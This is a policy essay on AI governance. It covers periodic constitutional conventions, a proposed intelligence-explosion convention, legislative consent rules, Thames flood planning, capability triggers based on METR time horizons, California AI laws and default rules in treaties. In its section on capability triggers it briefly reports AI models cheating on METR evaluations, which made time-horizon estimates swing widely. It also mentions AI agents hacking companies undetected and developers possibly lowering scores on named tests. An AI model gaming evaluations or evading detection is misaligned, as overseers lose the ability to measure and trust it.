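Fourteen American states have an older device for guaranteeing a forum. Their constitutions require officials to ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. Five states, including Alaska and Hawaii, hold this vote every ten years. Michigan holds it every sixteen, and the other eight, including New York and Ohio, every twenty.

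The idea resembles Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws, except that the old constitution stays in force if voters reject a convention. It also puts the question to voters without relying on legislators, who might never propose a convention that could cut their own powers.

Voters now rarely approve a state constitutional convention when the question comes up automatically on the ballot. The last convention called this way met in Rhode Island in 1986, after a vote in 1984. From then until the end of 2024, states put the question to voters more than thirty times, and none of those votes led to a convention. In New York in 2017, about 83% voted no.

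Michigan's question came round again on 3 November 2026. In 2010 two-thirds of those who answered it had said no.

Some proposals failed because of the rules for counting votes. In Maryland in 2010, about 54% of those who answered the question wanted a convention, but the proposal failed because the state constitution required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, and many people had left the question blank. Hawaii's supreme court reached a similar result after a 1996 vote by counting blank ballots as votes against.

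Legislators can also obstruct the guarantee. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every twenty years on whether to hold a constitutional convention, but the last vote was in 1970. Maryland's voters approved a convention in 1950, but the legislature never passed the law needed to hold it. Michigan's constitution gives legislators less room to obstruct. After a yes vote, the state must elect delegates within six months, one from each legislative district, and they convene the following October even if the legislature objects.

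Even where officials put the convention question to voters promptly and count the votes generously, voters usually reject it. They regularly approve individual amendments, but a convention could propose changes to any part of the constitution. Many groups would rather keep a flawed text than risk the part they care about most. Unions worry that a convention would weaken pension rights, and gun owners and abortion campaigners worry about their own clauses, so groups that agree on little else fund the same campaign against it.

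Florida avoids this with a Constitution Revision Commission of 37 members that meets automatically every twenty years. The commission puts its proposals straight to the voters, who don't vote on whether to convene it. Voters rejected all eight of its proposals in 1978, passed eight of nine in 1998, and passed all seven that reached the ballot in 2018. The governor appoints fifteen of the members, including the chair, and legislative leaders appoint most of the rest, so the commission is less independent of the people in power than an elected convention would be.

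A forum that hardly ever meets may still have some value. Legislators who fear a convention have a reason to deal with the complaints that might produce one, though this effect is hard to measure. An unused guarantee also takes little to maintain. But its supporters should not count on it to raise q if every organised group can imagine losing something. For AI, that argues for a forum that has a short list of subjects, such as the safeguards for models above a certain level of ability, and that meets without a prior vote on whether to do so.

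### A convention for an intelligence explosion

William MacAskill (2026) proposes a forum that would exist mostly on paper until the world needed it. *Idea*, his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology advance as dramatically as it did in the industrial revolution, but over months or years.

The trigger would be a threshold marking the start of this period. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, investment and economic indicators as guidelines. Such a threshold may be hard to measure. The United States would commit in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once the panel confirmed the crossing, and to convene the convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did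 not try to steal the models.

Delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have few rules today. MacAskill's examples include limits on further AI development, ownership of resources in space, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, and how to keep democracy working once machines can replace soldiers and police.

He wants the convention to meet late enough that political leaders take the danger seriously and AI can help with the deliberation, but before one country is so far ahead that the others have nothing to bargain with. He argues that the United States could pause for a month and still be ahead if its lead is longer than a month, and that knowing the convention was coming would prompt think tanks and governments to prepare drafts.

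MacAskill says the strongest alternative is to write rules for each subject now. He replies that negotiators will know more at the threshold, and that planning a convention might encourage early rules anyway. The second point is plausible, since most of the drafting for a new constitution usually happens before the delegates meet. But then the plan depends on the early work it is supposed to make unnecessary. A month is long enough to settle the last disagreements over a prepared text, but the CCW's experts needed three years to agree on possible elements of a treaty on a single class of weapons.

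The largest gap in MacAskill's proposal is the voting rule. He expects that the United States would still be "calling the shots" for reasons of political feasibility, and he calls the precise details crucial but does not supply them. If the convention reached no agreement, American companies would resume work when the month ended, and the United States would be best placed to gain. As in the Intelsat talks, the leading party would have the least to fear from a deadlock. But the Americans became willing to settle those talks in 1971 because their share of the business was shrinking, and the United States would not face that pressure here.

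Ratification would take longer than the pause too. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and other countries have their own procedures. Governments sometimes apply an agreement provisionally while they wait. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade, operated that way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Delegates could do the same with the limits on AI development if their leaders already had the legal power to enforce those limits at home.

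The threshold may also never arrive, or the panel may declare it early. If governments put off ordinary rules because they expect a convention, harms that build up gradually could go unaddressed for years. But a government that doubts an intelligence explosion will ever happen might promise more now than it would once the event looked likely. Supporters of the plan could take advantage of this, though a promise made so lightly may be hard to enforce.

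Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a version of the proposal and calls it potentially feasible if governments can reach agreements quickly enough, but says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

The convention would be much more credible if governments created part of it now. They could appoint the expert panel, pay for a small secretariat, agree on a voting rule and hold a rehearsal every two years on a draft covering two or three subjects. The rehearsals would show which governments were willing to attend, and the secretariat would have a text ready if the panel had to call the convention itself.

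### Making the government ask first

Another proposal uses a forum that already exists, the legislature. A government would need its consent before giving AI a major role, for example in commanding military units or running police surveillance.

Under a consent rule, an executive that wants a deployment has to bring the question to a vote, because the deployment does not go ahead otherwise. With AIDA, ministers could let the matter drop and keep the status quo they were content with. The legislature already has members, staff, money, a calendar and a majority rule, so it needs only a law specifying when the government must seek its consent.

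Germany has a rule of this kind for sending armed forces abroad. Its constitutional court held in 1994 that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve armed deployments, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government submits a request covering the mission, the number of troops, the cost and the duration. The Bundestag can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. In an emergency the government can deploy troops first and seek approval immediately afterwards. Mandates usually last about a year, so each mission comes back for another vote, and the Bundestag can also withdraw its consent early.

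The Bundestag has almost always approved military missions, because the government that proposes them normally has a majority there. Needing its approval still forces ministers to put a mission's purpose and limits in writing, and to settle doubts within their coalition before the troops leave. A similar requirement for AI would have little effect on a government determined to misuse it and whose party obeyed. A higher voting threshold, such as two-thirds, would give the opposition a say, but could let it block useful systems for unrelated reasons.

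The rule's effectiveness would depend on how it defined a major deployment. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end military action within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, if Congress has not authorised it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the deadline by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". Germany's government made a similar argument when it sent crews to fly on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey in 2003 without a parliamentary vote, and the constitutional court ruled in 2008 that it had needed parliament's approval.

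AI deployments would be even easier to describe as minor, because an agency can start with a pilot that only advises officials and then gradually update the system until it acts alone. The law could avoid some of this by tying the duty to powers that outsiders can identify, such as detaining someone, stopping a benefit or using force, and by requiring a vote before any AI system exercised one of them without a person approving each case. It could also deny funds to any system that lacked consent, which would give auditors as well as courts a reason to check for it.

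## When should a decision come due if AI progress is fast?

A forum with members, money and a voting rule also needs to know when to decide. The delegates in Geneva gave themselves a calendar deadline, the end of 2028, and the Bundestag votes on most military missions about once a year. MacAskill's proposed convention would instead meet when AI crossed a measured threshold. He has also suggested timing laws by the amount of computing done since they passed, which he calls "subjective" time.

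However drafters decide when a decision comes due, they have to leave enough time for officials to notice that something has changed, legislators to pass a law, and agencies and companies to put it into effect. The total is the *lead time*, and a trigger should be met one lead time before the measure has to be working. Drafters can easily make the mistake of setting the trigger at the level of danger that worries them, which makes the response late by the whole lead time.

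### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a line of movable gates that protects central London from storm tides. As the sea rises, the barrier will eventually need to be upgraded or replaced. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the estuary up to 2100. The plan set out several possible sequences of works and a method for switching between them as evidence arrives, an approach known as *adaptation pathways*.

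The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, explains how the plan turns the measurements into deadlines. The required heights of the flood walls stay fixed, and only the deadlines for reaching them move. One limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because each closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance. The barrier had closed nearly 200 times in its first 40 years or so, but closures will become more frequent as the sea rises. Staff project when the average will reach 50, and the walls upstream must be raised by then so that the barrier can stay open on more tides.

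The Environment Agency finished its first full update of Thames Estuary 2100 in 2023. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new deadlines.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's upgrade or replacement | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

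The decision about the barrier moved ten years earlier because the agency concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it first thought, which raised the lead time from 20 years to 30. The date when the new defences must work did not change. The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between ten and fifteen. A body that sets a trigger therefore needs to measure its own delays as carefully as the hazard.

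Waiting has already proved useful. The 2012 plan favoured two options for the barrier, but a later economic review found that all the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the Environment Agency kept them all open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven, including storing floodwater on marshes and building a new barrier downstream. The agency will reassess them by 2030, ten years before the choice is due.

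Under the schedule in the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The first update was due in 2022 and came out in April 2023, but a delay of a few months hardly matters with 17 years left. A summary of the next five-yearly review appeared on the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026.

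Reviewing every five years works because the sea rises slowly. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, or less than two centimetres between reviews. At that rate, a 30-year lead time means acting when the sea is about 11 centimetres below the critical level. The rise is accelerating, so the real margin must be larger. The agency used the highest rate in the official projections for its review.

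The plan does not guarantee that a government will pay for the barrier in the 2040s. An independent group advising on the plan wrote to Therese Coffey, then the environment secretary, to ask for long-term funding and a legal footing in the planning system, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. A good calculation of when to decide raises q, the chance that someone returns to the question, only if somebody also has the money and the duty to act.

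### The same rule when the quantity doubles

The sea rises by roughly the same amount each year, so the trigger sits a fixed distance below the threshold. But the most widely cited measure of AI ability, METR's time horizon, grows exponentially. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a doubling time of about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter version based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.

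When a quantity doubles every d months and the lead time is L months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) while the institution is getting ready. The trigger therefore has to be

threshold ÷ 2^(L/d).

If a legislature needs 18 months to act and the doubling time is four months, four and a half doublings will occur in that time, about a 23-fold increase. The trigger must therefore be set at about 1/23 of the threshold. With a seven-month doubling time, it must be set at about one-sixth.

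| Lead time | Growth if doubling takes 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 23 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | 65,536 times | 4,096 times | 116 times |

The three-month column is close to METR's January 2026 estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024. The bottom row is the length of the EU AI Act's main review cycle. At the four-month rate, twelve doublings would occur between reports.

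Suppose legislators want a licensing law in place before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours, with a 50% success rate. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, they should start when it reaches about 7 hours, but if it doubles every seven months, they can wait until it reaches about 27 hours.

Scores also rise in jumps when new models are released. In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5 scored a little over 5 hours. Its successor, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored about 12. A trigger set at 7 hours would have taken effect only at 12, leaving about 15 months instead of 18 before the 160-hour mark. Drafters can allow for this by adding the usual gap between major releases to the lead time.

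### How the extrapolation could be wrong

The growth rate is the least reliable part of the calculation. If legislators assume that a doubling takes seven months and it actually takes four, the time horizon will go from 27 hours to 160 in about ten months, and the law will be eight months late. If they make the opposite mistake, they will start more than a year earlier than they had to. They could use that extra year to improve the bill, but they could not recover the eight months. This is a reason to plan for the faster rate, as the Environment Agency did for sea level rise, though starting early also means deciding with less evidence.

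Growth could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or if the pauses of 2026 become longer and more common. It could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research that improves them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists full automation of AI research among the problems that California's present law does not solve. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 18 months in the example would shrink to about 15. Legislators would have lost part of those three months before enough measurements came in to show the acceleration.

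Task length is also only a proxy for danger. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear beginning and end, and a system that manages them may still be poor at messier work. On the other hand, a 50% success rate is too low for someone who needs the job done properly the first time, but it may be enough for a hacker, who can try again. A legislature worried about cyberattacks might therefore need a much lower trigger than one worried about unemployment.

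### Why capability triggers are hard to read now

A measured capability is the most direct of the three triggers because it changes with the technology. The decision comes due sooner if progress speeds up, and nobody has to hold a pointless review if it stalls. But this trigger depends on good measurements, which have become less reliable just as the results have reached levels that matter.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, testers need both tasks it can do and plenty that it can't, and tasks that would take a person several days are expensive to build and check. This is a problem for the licensing example, because models passed the 7-hour trigger months ago and the 27-hour trigger is in the unreliable range.

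Dates based on these measurements are even less certain when models cheat on the tests. In June 2026 METR published time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard any of them as robust. The highest estimate is almost 25 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring method can move the date by 18 months, which is the legislature's whole lead time. In March METR corrected its method and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but an error of that size moves the date by little more than a month.

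Developers could exploit this without lying. They could argue for whichever scoring method kept a model below the threshold, give testers a weaker version, or train a model in a way that happened to lower its score on a named test. They could also use a model inside the company for months before anyone outside measured it.

Part of the remedy is to settle the method in advance. Zietsman points to the plans that American regulators accept for medical devices containing AI, in which the manufacturer states beforehand how its software may change and which performance results would send the device back to the regulator. This works best for a product with one job, such as reading a scan, where everybody agrees what counts as a mistake. It would be harder for a general-purpose model, but a law could at least specify in advance how to score a run in which the model cheats.

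A law could also require a decision when test results are inconclusive. If testers could not show that a model was below the trigger, the trigger would count as tripped. Anthropic and OpenAI have both similarly tightened their precautions when they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level. The drawback is that today's tests are so weak that nearly every major release might trip the trigger, and legislators would soon stop paying attention. An inconclusive result should therefore oblige them to hold a hearing and a vote, but should not ban anything by itself.

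Whoever does the measuring needs access to the models, which the companies currently provide. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. That doesn't mean METR got the answer wrong, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The Environment Agency, by contrast, can read a tide gauge without anyone's permission, and it had the Met Office, the national weather service, check its findings on sea level.

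Some physical quantities are easy to observe, so they can serve as triggers. Forethought suggests that restrictions on claiming resources in space could begin once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. The lead-time rule can test that threshold. Growing from 1% to parity takes between six and seven doublings. If the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's stayed the same size, governments would have less than seven years before the two were equal. Intelsat's members needed eight and a half years to put permanent terms in place, so 1% is probably too late for a treaty on that scale.

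Forethought also argues that governments could regulate the building of chips and power stations more easily than improvements in software, because physical construction is visible and takes time. Counts of new chips and power stations would make decent triggers for decisions about industrial growth, but they would miss a company that made its models much more capable on the computers it already had.

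### What a calendar date does well

A fixed date is the best trigger for revisiting a decision when the main risk is that people will forget the question or keep putting it off. Companies can't dispute whether the date has arrived, and officials can prepare for it by booking a hearing room, hiring staff and commissioning research.

A fixed review schedule doesn't adjust to the pace of AI progress. Legislators who set a four-year cycle in 2020, when they might have expected seven-month doublings, would have been planning for about 116-fold growth between reviews. At the four-month rate, growth would be 4,096-fold.

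People who prefer the existing rule can also delay the decision by keeping a committee busy until the session ends, without having to win the argument. A majority can vote to move the date, as the EU did with its requirements for high-risk systems. Companies can plan around a date too. A developer that expects stricter rules from January has a reason to release its model in December instead of testing it for another month.

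The Thames plan suggests a way to keep the advantages of a date with less rigidity. Every six months, a public body could estimate when AI is likely to cross a threshold, subtract the lead time, and publish the result as the date by which legislators have to decide. Outsiders could dispute the estimate, but the legislature would still have a specific date to put in its calendar. The body would need the power to change the date without asking the legislature first, and it should probably need stronger evidence to delay the date than to bring it forward.

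### What counting computation would add

MacAskill's subjective time is appealing because a year in which AI systems do ten times as much work contains more change than an ordinary year, and so should use up more of the law's term. It requires no test that a model could cheat on, and it speeds up automatically when the industry does.

A deadline measured in computing can come due too quickly. A law that lasts for ten years' worth of computing at the current rate would expire after about three years if the rate doubled annually. If legislators renewed it for the same amount of computing, the second term would last about 11 months and the third less than seven. Both would be too short for a legislature that needs 18 months to consider a renewal. Legislators could instead reset the allowance at each renewal to ten years' worth at the new rate, so that each term lasted about three years. This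 is nearly the same as a fixed three-year term, except that the term would shorten if growth sped up, which may be the best argument for measuring it in computing.

Like the computing thresholds in AI laws, this clock does not count improvements in how well developers use each operation. Total computing also includes a great deal of ordinary work, such as streaming video and payroll, from which a legislature can learn little about AI.

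The amount of computing used to improve AI would be a better measure. In November 2026, a panel of experts advising California recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Only the companies know this now. The figure might rise before AI abilities did, which would give the state some warning that doubling times were about to shorten. But companies would still decide what counted as AI development, and one that wanted a low figure could describe some of the work as product testing or move it to another jurisdiction. Auditors would therefore need to be able to check data centre records.

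No single way of setting the deadline is good enough, but different ways tend to fail for different reasons, so a law could combine them. It could come due for review on a fixed date, or earlier if a measured AI ability or a computing total reached a set threshold first. The date would ensure a review even if the measurements were faulty, while the thresholds could bring it forward if AI progressed unexpectedly fast. Zietsman's limits for governance documents would combine dates and events in much the same way.

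### California brings its deadlines forward

The other option is to shorten the lead time. California did some of this on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, according to a lawyers' briefing on Mondaq. SB 813 lets organisations that check AI models for risk apply for state certification. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register, and from January 2029 unregistered auditors may not do this work.

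Nine days later Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the certification criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline of 1 January 2028, and to start the register by 1 December 2027. It also gave the agency 59 days, until 16 November 2026, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

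The order's preamble says it was issued because people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents had hacked companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. These incidents determined the order's timing, although no law had named them as a trigger. The yearly reassessment of definitions in SB 53, the state's existing law on powerful models, was not due until January 2027.

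Newsom could act within days because legislators had already done the slow work of passing a bill. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows the bill was introduced on 21 February 2025, so it took about eighteen and a half months to become law, close to the lead time in the illustration. But passing a bill is only part of the lead time. On the original schedule, the criteria for certifying auditors were due about 34 months after the bill was introduced. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 360-fold in that period. The order cut the wait to 26 months, in which they would grow about 90-fold. That is a real improvement, but 90-fold growth is still hard to foresee.

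The order speeds up the state's work but doesn't change what AI companies must do. Neither new law requires developers to have an audit, although under SB 813 a company that has one can cite it if someone sues over harm from its model.

The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after they were due at the governor's office. They go much further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. CalMatters reported that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. That would help officials contain an accident, but it would shorten a lead time of years by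 less than two weeks.

According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted the legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were not due back until 7 December. If they met his deadline, the 18-month lead time would look far too pessimistic, at least for passing a bill. Other legislatures shouldn't rely on repeating this, because few will have draft bills ready, a departing governor and a recent run of alarming incidents at the same time. A law passed in a month can also be a bad one, and a shutdown order is no use until developers have built a way to carry it out and someone has tested it.

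The formula can estimate the value of this kind of preparation. Once California has certified auditors, a later law requiring audits could take effect much sooner, because the state would not have to build the profession first. If that cut the lead time from 18 months to six, the trigger could be set at about a third of the threshold instead of a twenty-third, and legislators would have an extra year of evidence before they had to decide.

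## What happens if nobody decides by the date?

If California's legislators miss Governor Newsom's 30-day target, the state keeps its existing AI laws. Drafters can choose harsher defaults, such as ending a rule, having a court step in, or penalizing the people who failed to decide. The choice matters because anyone who likes the default can wait, so everyone else has to work for an agreement.

### The rule ends: New START

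The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The treaty was due to last ten years from February 2011, and they could extend it only once, by up to five years. They extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have ended.

A cap on extensions should push the parties towards a successor, because they cannot keep renewing the old treaty. The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021 but never began serious talks on a replacement. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. American officials also wanted the next treaty to cover China's growing arsenal, and China refused to take part. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States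 did the same, but the two governments had signed nothing when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The cap made the next decision harder, because the American president could agree to the extension alone, whereas a new treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Both governments could also accept letting the treaty expire. Expiry didn't oblige either of them to build more weapons, and planners in Washington who worried about facing Russia and China together had come to value the freedom to do so. An end date puts pressure on the parties only if they would rather compromise than go without an agreement.

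### The rule continues: commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that manages whale hunting, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s. The members also promised to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990. The moratorium still stands more than 36 years after that date, because changing it takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

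The scientists did most of their part by working out a cautious formula for calculating safe catches, which the members accepted in principle in 1994. But the members never agreed on the inspection rules that had to go with it. In 2006 a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but the moratorium stayed in place. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to resume some commercial hunting and lost by 27 votes to 41, when it needed 51 of those 68 votes to pass.

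Countries opposed to whaling needed only a little more than a quarter of the votes to keep the ban, so they had no reason to compromise over inspection rules whose main purpose was to let hunting start again. The ban does not bind Norway, which formally objected in 1982 and has hunted commercially since 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

This default has probably been good for the whales, since several populations have recovered strongly. Continuing a ban by default makes sense when ending it by mistake would do more harm than keeping it by mistake. The default also meant that the review clause led to no decision on whether to lift the ban, even though the clause set a firm date and the science was largely finished.

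### Lawmakers move the date

Some defaults are so unwelcome to the people in charge that they act before the deadline, though often only to move the deadline. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties took effect only six days before those duties would have applied.

Canada has twice postponed a deadline on assisted dying. In March 2021 Parliament widened access but excluded people whose only medical condition is a mental illness. Senators thought a permanent exclusion might be unconstitutional and insisted on an end date, and the government agreed to one two years away. If Parliament did nothing, the exclusion would end and these patients could apply. As the date approached, ministers said the health system was not ready, and Parliament extended the exclusion by a year with eight days left. In February 2024 Parliament extended it again, to 17 March 2027.

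Ministers disliked the default enough to act each time, but a short bill to move the date was much easier to pass than a settled policy on psychiatric patients. The extensions may have been right, since a parliamentary committee had also concluded in early 2024 that the system was unprepared. But they left the underlying question open, and a third extension would be no harder to pass than the second.

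In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first general state law on AI in the US, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the National Law Review, Governor Jared Polis told legislators about his reservations when he signed it. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025, and that August they delayed the start by five months.

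Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. On 1 May senators introduced a replacement bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May. Passage took eight days, but legislators had been working on the subject since 2024. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, mentions several task forces, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* called the bill "years in the making". The new law starts on 1 January 2027, and the old one never took effect.

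Unlike the Canadian extensions, Colorado's replacement law is a decision about substance. According to *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Walker, legislators dropped the general duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. They kept or added duties toward the individuals affected. A company that uses an automated system in decisions about jobs, loans or housing must tell people so. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can ask for corrections and a human review.

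The default helped produce this result. Businesses and the governor disliked the 2024 law, but waiting would not get rid of it, because it would take effect automatically. Supporters of regulation could therefore insist on something in return for removing it. Canada's AI bill had never passed, so its supporters had nothing comparable to trade. Legislators were under pressure from the lawsuit as well as the June deadline.

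The lawsuit has also weakened the new deadline. At the request of both sides, a federal court ordered in April that the attorney general would not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The order also covers any replacement law. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the state's detailed rules are final. If the attorney general adopts the rules on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI has until 29 January to file, and the court has no deadline to rule. A company that ignores the new notice duties in January would therefore apparently never face state enforcement for it, though Jones Walker warns that people can still sue under existing discrimination laws.

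### Another body acts: South Africa and Kenya

Legislators cannot easily move a date that someone else has set. On 1 December 2005, in a case brought by Marié Fourie and Cecelia Bonthuys, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the marriage law unconstitutionally excluded same-sex couples. It gave Parliament a year to fix this. Otherwise, the words "or spouse" would automatically be added to the marriage vow in the existing statute, allowing same-sex couples to marry under it.

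The government first proposed a separate "civil partnership" for same-sex couples. After critics said this would fall short of the ruling, it changed the bill to let any couple choose either a marriage or a civil partnership. The National Assembly passed the bill by 230 votes to 41 on 14 November 2006, and the law took effect on 30 November, a day before the deadline.

The court's default left opponents with little to gain from delay, because same-sex marriage would become legal whatever they did. By acting, legislators could still have some influence over the form it took. They put the change in a separate statute and let state marriage officers refuse, on grounds of conscience, to marry same-sex couples. Parliament removed that exemption in 2020. It was just as important that the words would have entered the law without anyone having to sign or enforce anything.

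Kenya's 2010 constitution relies on a harsher threat, the dissolution of Parliament, but somebody has to carry it out. Article 261 sets deadlines for Parliament to pass the laws the constitution requires. The National Assembly can extend a deadline once, by up to a year, with a two-thirds vote. If Parliament still fails, anyone can go to the High Court, which can order Parliament to act. If Parliament disobeys, the Chief Justice must advise the president to dissolve it, and the president must do so.

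One of the required laws would limit either gender to two-thirds of the seats in Kenya's Parliament. Parliament used its one extension, missed the new date in 2016 and then missed a deadline set by the High Court in 2017. On 21 September 2020 Chief Justice David Maraga advised President Uhuru Kenyatta to dissolve Parliament. Within days a High Court judge suspended the advice while court challenges to it were pending. Kenyatta did not dissolve Parliament, which sat until the 2022 election.

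Legislators usually care a great deal about keeping their seats, so the threat of dissolution gave them a reason to act. But sitting members, most of them men, also stood to lose from a gender rule, and they had good reason to doubt that the president would punish his allies by dissolving a Parliament in which his own side had a majority. South Africa's court did not have to rely on anyone else in this way.

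### A penalty falls: the American budget cuts

In August 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans until 23 November to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts, known as the sequester, would start in January 2013. They would be split equally between defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and domestic programmes that Democrats cared about. Congress made the cuts crude on purpose so that neither party would accept them.

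The committee gave up on 21 November 2011. Congress later delayed the cuts by two months, and they began on 1 March 2013, taking about $85 billion from that year's budgets.

The long gap between the deadline and the penalty was part of the problem, because an election fell in between. Suppose two parties are dividing a settlement worth 100. One expects to get 80 by waiting and the other expects 60, because each thinks it will win the next election. No division of 100 satisfies both. A penalty of 30 each lowers the value of waiting to 50 and 30, which makes a deal possible. If the parties think the penalty will take effect only with probability p, their expectations add up to 140 − 60p, which is less than 100 only if p is above two-thirds. Congress will struggle to make them that confident, because it can repeal its own penalty.

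Some members also minded the penalty less than they had expected. Many Republicans came to see the spending cuts as a success despite their effect on defence. Congress repaired the parts that caused visible harm. When the cuts put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave in April 2013 and delayed flights, both chambers passed a fix within a week. Later budget deals eased the spending limits several times.

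### An incomplete rule opens the door: seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, but its members have not finished the rules for commercial mining. A 1994 agreement lets a state that sponsors a mining company demand that the Authority's Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and the company applies to mine, the Council must still consider the application and "provisionally approve" a plan of work, using the general terms of the Law of the Sea Convention.

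Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made the demand in summer 2021. When the two years ended on 9 July 2023, the rules were still unfinished. The Council set a new target of July 2025 and missed that too.

This default was alarming enough to make the Council meet more often. Countries that wanted a ban or a long pause, more than 35 of them by 2025, could no longer prevent mining just by leaving the rules unfinished. But lawyers disagreed about whether "provisionally approve" let the Council say no, and each side could read the clause in its own favour. The Council also declared that mining should not start without rules, which reassured members who were in no hurry to write them.

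Under the Authority's ordinary voting rules, if its technical commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each of its voting groups. If the Council doesn't decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the application is approved. In April 2025 The Metals Company instead applied for permission from the United States, which is not a member of the Authority and has its own seabed mining law from 1980. Countries that were delaying the Authority's rules had assumed that companies would wait for the rules to be finished.

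### Who could live with the default?

| If nobody decides | Case | Could the deciders move the date? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule ends | New START | Once | No successor |
| The rule continues | Whaling moratorium | No need to | Ban still in force |
| An exclusion ends | Assisted dying in Canada | Yes, with a short bill | Moved twice |
| A strict law starts | Colorado's AI law | Yes | Delayed, then replaced |
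| A court's wording applies | Same-sex marriage in South Africa | No | New law a day early |
| The president must dissolve Parliament | Gender rule in Kenya | Once | No law, no dissolution |
| Automatic cuts | US budget, 2011 | Yes | Cuts fell, Congress later softened them |
| Applications proceed without rules | Seabed mining | In effect, by ignoring it | Deadline missed |

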